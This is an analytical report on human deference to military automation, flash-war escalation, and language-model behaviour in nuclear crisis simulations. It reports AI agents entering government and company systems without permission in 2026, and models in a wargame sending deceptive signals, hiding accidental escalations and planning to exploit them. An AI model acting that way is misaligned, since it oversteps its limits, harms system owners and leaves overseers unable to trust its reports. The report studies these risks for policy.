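Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how readily people defer to AI in a military task. They recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. They practised on five aircraft and learned how well they had done, then judged ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer,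 and participants could keep their own or change it. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was correct.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, and with other differences held constant, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who got every practice aircraft right changed their answer after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent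 for those who got none right.

Changing an answer was often right, because the advice was sometimes correct. These rates measure deference to AI, but not how much of it was misplaced. A later experiment separated justified deference from misplaced deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, they counted cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer.

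| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all contradictions | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Kept a wrong answer, as a share of all contradictions | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were about half as likely as the civilians to follow wrong advice, even after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. They also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while that description made almost no difference among the young civilians.

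Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the result, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The civilians took part in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI tools became much more familiar in between. The cadets knew more about AI, but knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice in this experiment. This finding is hard to reconcile with the pattern in the larger sample, and it weakens the case that teaching officers about AI would be enough.

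Both experiments probably made it easier to resist wrong advice than a warning centre would. Participants committed to their own answer before they heard the machine's, whereas a warning officer's work usually begins with the machine's alarm. Participants also received wrong advice often. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An early-warning system that had been right every day for years would therefore be especially hard to doubt. But a real officer might be more careful than the participants, none of whom thought a wrong answer might start a war.

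### USS Vincennes, 1988: accurate data, misread

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf. All 290 people on board died, according to *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once and displays them to the crew. The crew told their captain that the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter, and then that it was descending towards them, although it was climbing.

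The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the sensor data were accurate. The mistaken identification of the airliner as an F-14 probably began with an identification signal that Iranian fighters used. A crew member had set his equipment to listen for signals from around the joint civilian and military airport at Bandar Abbas. The equipment did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away, so he may have picked up a signal from another aircraft still near the airport.

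The investigators could not explain the false reports of a descent. Three other crew members agreed with the man who made them, but it is unclear whether they did so independently. Such agreement can be as misleading among people as it is among sensors. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role.

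The crew had strong reasons to expect an attack. Their ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, intelligence reports had warned of something unusual that holiday weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Because an attack already seemed likely, ambiguous evidence looked convincing. The captain had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the aircraft, and 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and his order to fire. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed the investigation, doubted that the altitude error had determined the captain's decision, which he defended as reasonable given the time pressure. He was judging his own service's conduct, but his point about the time pressure is hard to dispute.

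The crew of the Vincennes failed to get the aircraft's correct altitude from their Aegis system, although the system had it. The chairman wanted engineers to examine whether the large display could show directly that an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending". He also wrote that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that judgment to people. Kahn and colleagues instead use the Vincennes as an example of people rejecting a machine's correct answer. They write that Aegis identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew overruled it, which the official investigation does not support.

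### Patriot, 2003: a wrong classification, trusted

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. In the F-18's case, it reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar.

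The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote in *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Patriot System Performance* (2005) that the Patriot missile defense system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 per missile. With 60 Patriot units operating, there were millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy missile, so even a very low error rate could produce deaths. Patriot probably destroyed all nine missiles, but it also produced fatal false alarms. A nuclear warning system could likewise be excellent at detecting real missiles and still produce fatal false alarms.

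Patriot operators had little independent evidence to help them catch an error. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and data links to other radars were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone", as the board put it. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened some of the skills that officers needed to track everything else in the air.

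The loss of the F-18 is especially relevant to nuclear warning because commanders had just added a human check. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades and led the Army's study of the accidents, describes what happened in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the loss of the Tornado, units put their launchers on standby so the system could stay in automatic mode but not fire until someone had taken a second look. When the false missile appeared, the officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker, searching for a ballistic missile, found the F-18 instead.

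The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure, so a person in the loop took the decisive step without intending to. Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on automatic mode, but the Army went on to use less experienced crews and train them less. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

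The two disasters have different remedies. A crew that trusted its instruments more might not have shot down Flight 655, but more trust in the computer would have made the Patriot accidents more likely.

### Distrust of a correct warning

People can also reject a machine's output when they should accept it, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In a nuclear warning centre, this could mean dismissing a warning of a real attack. Frequent false alarms could encourage this. If 99 of 100 alarms in calm times are false, an officer who dismisses every one will almost always be right, and may keep dismissing them when an attack has become more likely.

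In the West Point experiment, the more common error was rejecting the AI's correct advice. Cadets and civilians together kept a wrong answer 947 times after the AI had given them the right one, and switched to a wrong answer only 163 times. The cadets were no better than the civilians at accepting correct advice, so whatever protected them from wrong advice did not help here. Some participants may have been sure of their first answer without distrusting AI in particular. Either way, simply telling officers to be sceptical could make them miss more real warnings.

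The usual reply is that better training and design can reduce both errors at once by helping people tell good outputs from bad ones. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, argue that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and procedures. The changes proposed or made after the two disasters show what this can involve. The proposed altitude display for Aegis would have made accurate data easier to believe without making wrong data more persuasive. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the friendly-fire cases to Patriot training, taught operators to question why the system had classified an object as it did, and gave them more help from higher headquarters in checking a decision to fire.

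Hawley thinks such measures have limits. The Army did not lengthen training much, and he doubts that any training prepares people well to supervise a machine that is almost always right. The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre described the problem to his staff as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The problem would be worse in nuclear warning. With one false alarm every eleven years, as in the Bayes example, most officers would finish their posting without seeing one. They could practise only on simulated alarms, and NORAD learned in 1979 that these must be kept well away from the live system.

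### What a human check needs

For decades, American policy has required "positive human control" over automated air defences. Hawley writes that nobody has clearly defined the phrase, and that in practice it can mean little more than having a "warm body" at the console. That person can stop a false warning only if they have enough time to examine it, permission to reject it, and evidence not already shaped by the same software.

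Under Blair's timetable, warning teams have three minutes between the satellite's detection and their report, which is short but longer than people had in the experiments. That may be enough time to look at the raw satellite picture, ask whether another command post sees the same thing and check the sensor's condition. It is probably not enough to work out why a machine-learning program produced its score, so any explanation would have to be ready before the alarm. The Federation of American Scientists wants developers to test such systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, since results from rested volunteers might be too optimistic.

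Independent evidence is more useful than a second opinion on the same evidence. Several people reading one AI summary would probably make the same mistake, and adding more people would mostly make the group more confident. One officer with direct access to the radar data could do more to catch the mistake. The F-18 case shows that officers also need to know what the machine will do next, or they may approve an action while believing they are only preparing for it.

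Authority depends partly on written rules, like the instructions that required Strategic Air Command's duty officer to alert the bomber crews in June 1980. The West Point researchers point out that a procedure telling staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants would cause errors unrelated to individual bias. The risk to an officer's career matters too. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in the F-18 case for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. An officer who could be punished either for overruling the machine or for trusting it has little reason to exercise judgment.

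After a Patriot battery shot down an F-18, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, required batteries to get its authorisation for each shot, which meant someone outside the battery could refuse. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so in Hawley's view the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

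## Could automated systems start a strategic crisis within seconds?

Automated weapons or software on two sides could start fighting each other within seconds. A strategic crisis takes longer, because leaders must first hear of the fighting and conclude that it threatens their nuclear forces. The Patriot battery that shot down the F-18 in 2003 shows how quickly such fighting could start. No comparable incident involving nuclear weapons is on record, and there is no public evidence that any nuclear-armed state lets a computer order a launch by itself.

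### Three clocks

The claim about seconds runs together three processes with very different speeds:

| Process | Typical steps | Time | Does it wait for a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine action | Probe a network, jam a signal, fire an air-defence missile in automatic mode | Milliseconds to seconds | No, once someone has switched it on |
| Nuclear launch decision | Assess a warning, brief the leader, decide, send the order | Minutes | Yes |
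| Political crisis | Learn of an event, find its cause, consult, alert forces, negotiate | Minutes to days | Yes |

Even automated processes are often slower than the word "automated" suggests. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said in November 2026 that the time between finding a software weakness and exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That shorter interval still leaves hours before the attack begins.

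Human checks are firmest on the decision to launch, and the United States has pledged since 2022 to keep a person in the loop. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that no American nuclear delivery system has autonomous capability today. His colleague Chris McGuire thinks AI might make many decisions once a nuclear war is under way, but he wants a person to make the first one, which is the decision that matters for an accidental crisis.

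The American pledge does not cover conventional weapons or cyber tools. A more plausible scenario is therefore that automated systems act within seconds and leaders face a nuclear crisis minutes or hours later.

### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

A flash war is a conflict that automated systems on opposing sides escalate faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Staff at the two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the crash in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

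Traders were already nervous about Greece's debts that day. At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager started a program to sell about $4 billion of "E-Mini" futures, contracts whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies, to protect against falling share prices. The program set its pace by the volume of recent trading, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and passed them on, often to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though few people wanted to keep the contracts.

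By 2:45 the fund manager had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Sellers who wanted to change their holdings rather than make a quick profit had sold a net 80,000 contracts, while buyers with the same aim had bought only 50,000. The price had fallen more than 5 percent in under five minutes.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back, and prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33. The SEC (2010) also dated the start of the rebound to this stop. Misunderstood Finance (2010) reproduces the regulators' explanation that a pause gives people time to reconsider their strategies and algorithms time to reset. The pause worked because other traders changed their behaviour afterwards, while the fund manager's program kept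 selling into the rising market until 2:51.

The five-second stop did not fix a second shortage of buyers, which had begun at about 2:45 in the shares of individual companies. Some of these shares sold for a cent because the only remaining offers were placeholder prices. Regulators and exchanges then introduced pauses for individual shares. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second stop had worked well, but warned that it might be too short if important news were driving prices down.

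### Where the comparison with war fails

The exchange could stop every trader at once because they all traded through its computers, but nobody has that power over two states at war. A government that paused its own systems would have to trust the enemy to do the same, or accept the damage if the enemy did not.

In a market crash, falling prices attract buyers who think they have found a bargain, but damage in a war does not automatically attract peacemakers. Regulators found no manipulation in the 2010 flash crash, only one firm hedging abruptly, as Drum (2010) noted, whereas an enemy in a war could deliberately keep an exchange of fire going. After the crash, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but governments cannot undo a military strike, even if they apologise and pay compensation.

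Physical distance makes war slower than trading. Ships, aircraft and missiles need minutes or hours to reach their targets, and militaries have a limited number of them. The comparison with trading therefore fits computer networks and close-range air defences much better than a war across an ocean. Even the flash crash took 13 minutes from the first sale to the trading pause, though the steepest drop took much less time.

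### A simple feedback example

A small calculation shows how automated retaliation could grow. It is purely illustrative, and its numbers do not come from any real forces. Suppose that one side uses an amount of force F₀, and that each side then answers every blow with r times the force it received. After n replies, the force is:

Fₙ = F₀ × rⁿ

If r is 1.2, each reply is 20 percent stronger than the last, and the thirtieth reply is about 237 times as strong as the first act. If r is 0.8, the exchange dies away. The table also shows what happens when growth is limited in two ways. One is to cap every reply at five times the first act, and the other is to pause after ten replies while both sides lower r from 1.2 to 0.8.

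| Number of replies | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 | r = 1.2 with a ceiling of 5 | r = 1.2, then a pause and r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.11 | 5 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 38 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.66 |
| 30 | 237 | 0.001 | 5 | 0.07 |

If each reply is r times as strong as the act before it, escalation depends on r and the number of replies, not their speed. When r is 1.2, the thirtieth reply is 237 times as strong as the first act. Machines that reply once a second would reach that level in half a minute, while governments that reply once a day would take a month. People have many chances to lower r in a month but almost none in half a minute. A pause helps only if someone uses it to lower r, because if both sides resume at 1.2, they still reach the same level, but later.

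A ceiling on the force of each reply limits escalation even when no one has time to think. The exchange continues, but a ceiling of 5 times the first act cuts the total force of all 30 replies from about 1,420 times the first act to about 130. It also limits growth if only one side adopts it, because the other side then never answers more than 5 and so never uses more than 6. Restraint by one side can also be enough to shrink the exchange slowly. If one side replies with 1.2 times the force it received and the other with 0.8 times, each pair of replies multiplies the force by 0.96.

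r can exceed 1 even if neither side wants escalation. If both intend to reply in exact proportion but overestimate by 20 percent what they have suffered, r is 1.2. In practice, force cannot be measured on a single scale. A government might count one damaged warning radar as worse than a hundred destroyed trucks, so an exchange that looked limited to one side could suddenly become a nuclear matter for the other.

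### From a damaged radar to a nuclear alarm

That jump is possible because many satellites, radars and communications networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces. American infrared satellites, for example, also report shorter-range missiles in regional wars. An enemy who attacked them to weaken local missile defences would also weaken the warning of a nuclear attack. Specialists call this overlap entanglement. In an automated version, the path could run as follows:

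1. Within seconds, a drone or a piece of attacking software disables a shared radar or data link.
2. Operators notice the gap at once but need minutes or hours to learn whether a fault, an intruder or a strike caused it.
3. Leaders who fear a nuclear strike order precautions. Bombers take off and mobile missiles leave their bases.
4. The other side detects these movements and has to decide whether they are defensive.

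Only the first step happens at machine speed, and people could stop the process at any later step. But the first step makes that harder because, with the radar gone, no second sensor would contradict a satellite's false alarm. Under NORAD's Cold War rule on sensor outages, the outage itself could have counted as a sign of attack.

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and American officials told Kyiv they were worried. Russia's nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to an attack on critical sites if losing them would undermine its ability to retaliate, but Moscow did not treat the Armavir strike as grounds for one. Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball wrote in September 2026 that autonomous weapons could provoke nuclear retaliation by attacking nuclear-related infrastructure, and that India launched "such an attack" on Pakistan in 2025.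 He leaves open whether autonomous weapons carried it out, and Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons. Both cases suggest that states do not automatically escalate after attacks on such sites. But neither attacker could have followed up with a disarming nuclear strike on a large arsenal, which is what an American or Russian planner would fear.

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI-enabled conventional weapons and cyber operations could give even states without nuclear weapons new ways to disrupt nuclear command systems. It adds that a nuclear-armed state worried about its ability to retaliate might turn to launch on warning. Vaddi describes one such use of AI as a benefit, because conventional drones already circling in the region could destroy mobile missile launchers, and the United States would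 then need fewer nuclear weapons for those targets. That might well allow smaller arsenals. But the state that owned the launchers would see the drones as attacking its nuclear forces, and the American pledge about human control does not cover conventional drones.

### Two experiments with automated forces

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the American research organisation RAND ran a wargame to test how automated forces affect a crisis. Players directed AI and autonomous systems in a conventional conflict and chose how much autonomy to give them. The speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed the autonomy settings to show resolve and commitment to the fight, but doing so gave them less chance to stop the machines.

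The RAND researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence depends on, especially signals of de-escalation. If a commander held back a ship to show restraint, the enemy's software might not register the gesture. They also thought that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones. These conclusions rest largely on one game, which RAND presents as exploratory. It shows that fast systems can escalate a conflict against their owners' wishes, but not how often this would happen.

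In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran a larger set of crisis games as a randomised trial, varying how much AI a rival great power had. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports no observable effect on strategy. Players continued to combine diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools. This is compatible with RAND's result, because CSIS studied how people respond to a rival who may have AI, whereas the escalation in RAND's game came from the speed of the machines. Together, the two results suggest that leaders overreacting to a rival's AI is less of a danger than their own systems acting before leaders are consulted.

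### When AI companies' agents entered other people's systems

In 2026 there were real cases of software starting an incident that nobody had ordered. The software consisted of agents, programs built on AI models that carry out a task over many steps. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent with the task of researching medical spending entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission. It reached aggregate health statistics, file names and parts of the portal's internal program files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that the government gave to parliament:

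| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

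The public learned of the intrusion on 24 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and wanted investigators to examine why the government's own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI told the government it had spent the weeks after the discovery "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*), and it later apologised. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

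In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an AI review. One, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to consider mandatory reporting of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" within a fixed time. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations do not themselves create a duty to report. The government also plans to create a regulator and is considering making it a crime to fail to prevent such incidents.

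Other disclosures were also slow. About 700 OpenAI agents broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not notice until 19 July, according to AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that the European Union's AI Office judged OpenAI's report insufficient and opened an investigation. They add that Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI waited until after a Reuters report to confirm that its agents had taken over a German wiki. OpenAI said in its statement that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges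 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

OpenAI agents also obtained public data from the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission in ways OpenAI had not intended, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. Researchers at the AI safety company Transluce found an unsuccessful attempt to break into an Education Department site as well. OpenAI denied that any of this was a breach. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials had warned in August of such unintended intrusions.

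No public account shows that any of these agents reached a nuclear warning or command system, or any other strategic system. The closest case is suspicious activity that Transluce found involving the websites of several government bodies, including the US Navy. Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites* reports that Transluce could not establish whether OpenAI's agents were responsible, and access to a navy's website does not imply access to its missiles. This is only partly reassuring, because most of the evidence comes from companies reviewing their own agents, and a government would probably not announce an intrusion into its nuclear network.

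### Why a victim could take an accident for an attack

A deliberate attack and an accident can leave similar traces. In early July, the same month as the Hugging Face intrusion, suspected Chinese-linked operators used AI agents against 21 Taiwanese government systems, according to AI Central's *Agents Attack*. The agents then moved on to Taiwan's civilian nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. In both cases, defenders faced many agents that worked in parallel and changed tactics when something failed. The people behind the agents had different intentions, but nobody can determine intent directly from server records.

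Three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, drew this distinction in new guidance on 16 October. They defined a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches its limits without instructions from an operator or an adversary. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* welcomes the category and argues for a shared international record of such incidents. It also cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. The testers had deliberately removed some safeguards, so this is not a failure rate for ordinary products, but it shows that uninstructed intrusions are more than a freak event.

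If such an agent had entered a Chinese network that carried both ordinary military traffic and nuclear orders during a confrontation over Taiwan, Chinese officers would have seen an intrusion from an American company that also works for the Pentagon. Washington would have said it was an accident, but it would also have said that if it had ordered the attack. The officers would have found this even harder to believe because, in such a crisis, they would already have thought an American attack likely. Australia, by contrast, is an American ally, was at peace, and learned of the intrusion from the company responsible.

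A quick, credible explanation would help most, but the law is unlikely to produce one. California requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fischer and Presta think that no breakout so far has clearly met the legal definition of such an incident. A report within a day might come soon enough in a crisis as long as the one over Cuba, but it would come too late for officers assessing a missile warning. The United States and China could share an explanation through the AI incident channel they announced in September, but only after someone had found one. In the Australian case, OpenAI did not know until August that there was an incident to explain.

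## What do language models recommend in simulated nuclear crises?

In simulations, language models often recommend nuclear threats. They also often recommend nuclear strikes in long games that one side has to win, but almost never when researchers ask for a single decision. These recommendations matter even if no government gives language models a role in launch orders, because a staff officer could ask one for options during a crisis. In these experiments, a model "chooses" an option only in the sense that it produces text selecting it.

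### The first experiments

In the 2024 study *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues had a single model play eight invented countries at once for 14 simulated days. According to Elbaum and Panter (2025), who reused the design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, each country picked from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and another language model then updated the state of the world for the next day. Each run began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack.

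All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. GPT-4-Base was the worst, and it was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers people rate highly. Most actions were still peaceful. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe the violent and nuclear ones as rare outliers. The study had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have been more careful.

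*Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared how models and national-security experts responded to the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, which included no nuclear options. Some later researchers write that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and others that they could be, but both groups say the models' answers changed with the details of the scenario. A newer comparison, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), found that both people and models chose more severe actions in the second round of a geopolitical scenario than in the first, with people somewhere in the middle of the range.

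### A tournament with winners

The most detailed nuclear simulation so far is by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

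In each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of its intentions, which could be a lie, and the action it would actually take. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move first. The actions formed a ladder of 30 rungs, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each rung a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

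The rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the higher rung gained territory, and it gained more when the gap was larger. A large enough lead ended the game at once. Mutual destruction occurred only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war in the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win.

The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of its game against a copy of itself.

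| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or higher) | "Tactical use" (450 or higher) | Strategic threat (850 or higher) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Headlines are most likely to quote the paper's figure of 95 percent, or 20 of 21 games, which it gives for two different results. In 95 percent of games both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons, and in 95 percent at least one side reached the level that Payne calls tactical nuclear use. A headline saying that AI used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of wargames would follow his wording but might overstate his data. The "tactical use" level starts with a limited nuclear strike at 450 but includes every higher rung, and the rungs at 850 and 950 are threats to destroy cities. Three times,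 a player made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The risk of overstatement is greater for individual models, because Claude's highest rung was usually 850. A headline claiming all-out nuclear war in 95 percent of games would be false, because all-out war occurred only three times.

In roughly 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight concessions below zero on the ladder, which ranged from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. The most conciliatory action they chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may make concessions harder to learn than escalation. The scoring is a simpler explanation for at least part of this pattern, because a player who made a concession would usually have lost territory and gained nothing in return.

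Nuclear threats rarely worked either. Opponents de-escalated in the next turn after only 25 percent of actions at the level of nuclear signalling or above.

### Accidents that only one side knew about

Payne also built accidents into the game. When a player chose an action at 125 or higher, the program sometimes replaced it with one that was one to three rungs higher, to represent a garbled order, an unauthorised act or a technical fault. The probability was 5, 10 or 15 percent, depending on whether the player had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. The program told the affected player that the escalation was unintended, but showed the opponent only the higher action.

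There were 46 of these accidents, and 18 of the 21 games (86 percent) had at least one. Payne set the accident probabilities himself, so these counts don't measure how often real accidents happen, but the games can show how models respond to one.

GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of an accident. In one game it had chosen 950, a final warning before a strategic strike, and the accident moved it up the last rung. In the other it had chosen 725, a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, and the accident moved it up three rungs, the most the rules allowed. GPT-5.2 had already made an extreme choice each time, so the accidents did not turn a calm situation into a nuclear war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

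The second of those accidents also undermines one of Payne's main examples of deception. He describes GPT-5.2 as building a reputation for restraint over 18 turns and then exploiting it with a surprise strike. But in the turn of the strike, GPT-5.2 both signalled and chose 725, and the accident raised its recorded action to 1,000. If the other records also include accidental increases, the problem could be widespread. Payne's percentages imply that about 105 actions went well beyond their signals, and up to 46 of those could have been accidents.

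No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the program prompted the affected player to consider doing so. Some planned to exploit the mistake. After one accident, Gemini reasoned privately that its opponent now probably thought Gemini was more reckless than it was, and that it could use this impression to secure its gains.

The opponents treated accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. Suspecting intent was reasonable, since models often deliberately went further than they had signalled. But accidents were common enough that an opponent should have considered them too, especially if it had already had one itself.

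No model admitted to an accident, so the tournament cannot show whether an admission would have calmed the other side. India took two days to acknowledge its stray missile in 2022, and Pakistan did not retaliate while it waited for an explanation. The models in Payne's games disclosed less than India did and were more suspicious than Pakistan, but they were also competing for territory under rules that penalized restraint.

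### Deadlines and a warning of attack

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. Most ended sooner, when one side built up a winning lead, but if neither had done so by the deadline, whoever held more territory won. The difference had a striking effect on GPT-5.2:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
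|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |

GPT-5.2 reached the "tactical use" level in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. In the last turn of one game, it reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Payne suspects that reinforcement learning from human feedback trained the model to prefer restraint until defeat looks certain, though he acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

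The deadline may be only part of the cause, because the games with deadlines also had more frightening stories. In one, losing meant the end of the government and the imprisonment or execution of its leaders. In another, called First Strike, Payne told the players that "success requires decisive nuclear action". He concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. A better test would run the same story with and without a time limit.

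First Strike also comes closest of these experiments to a false warning. Both players received the same briefing, in which intelligence agencies had high confidence that the other side was in the final stages of preparing a massive nuclear attack. Neither side had made a move yet, so the warning had no basis in the game.

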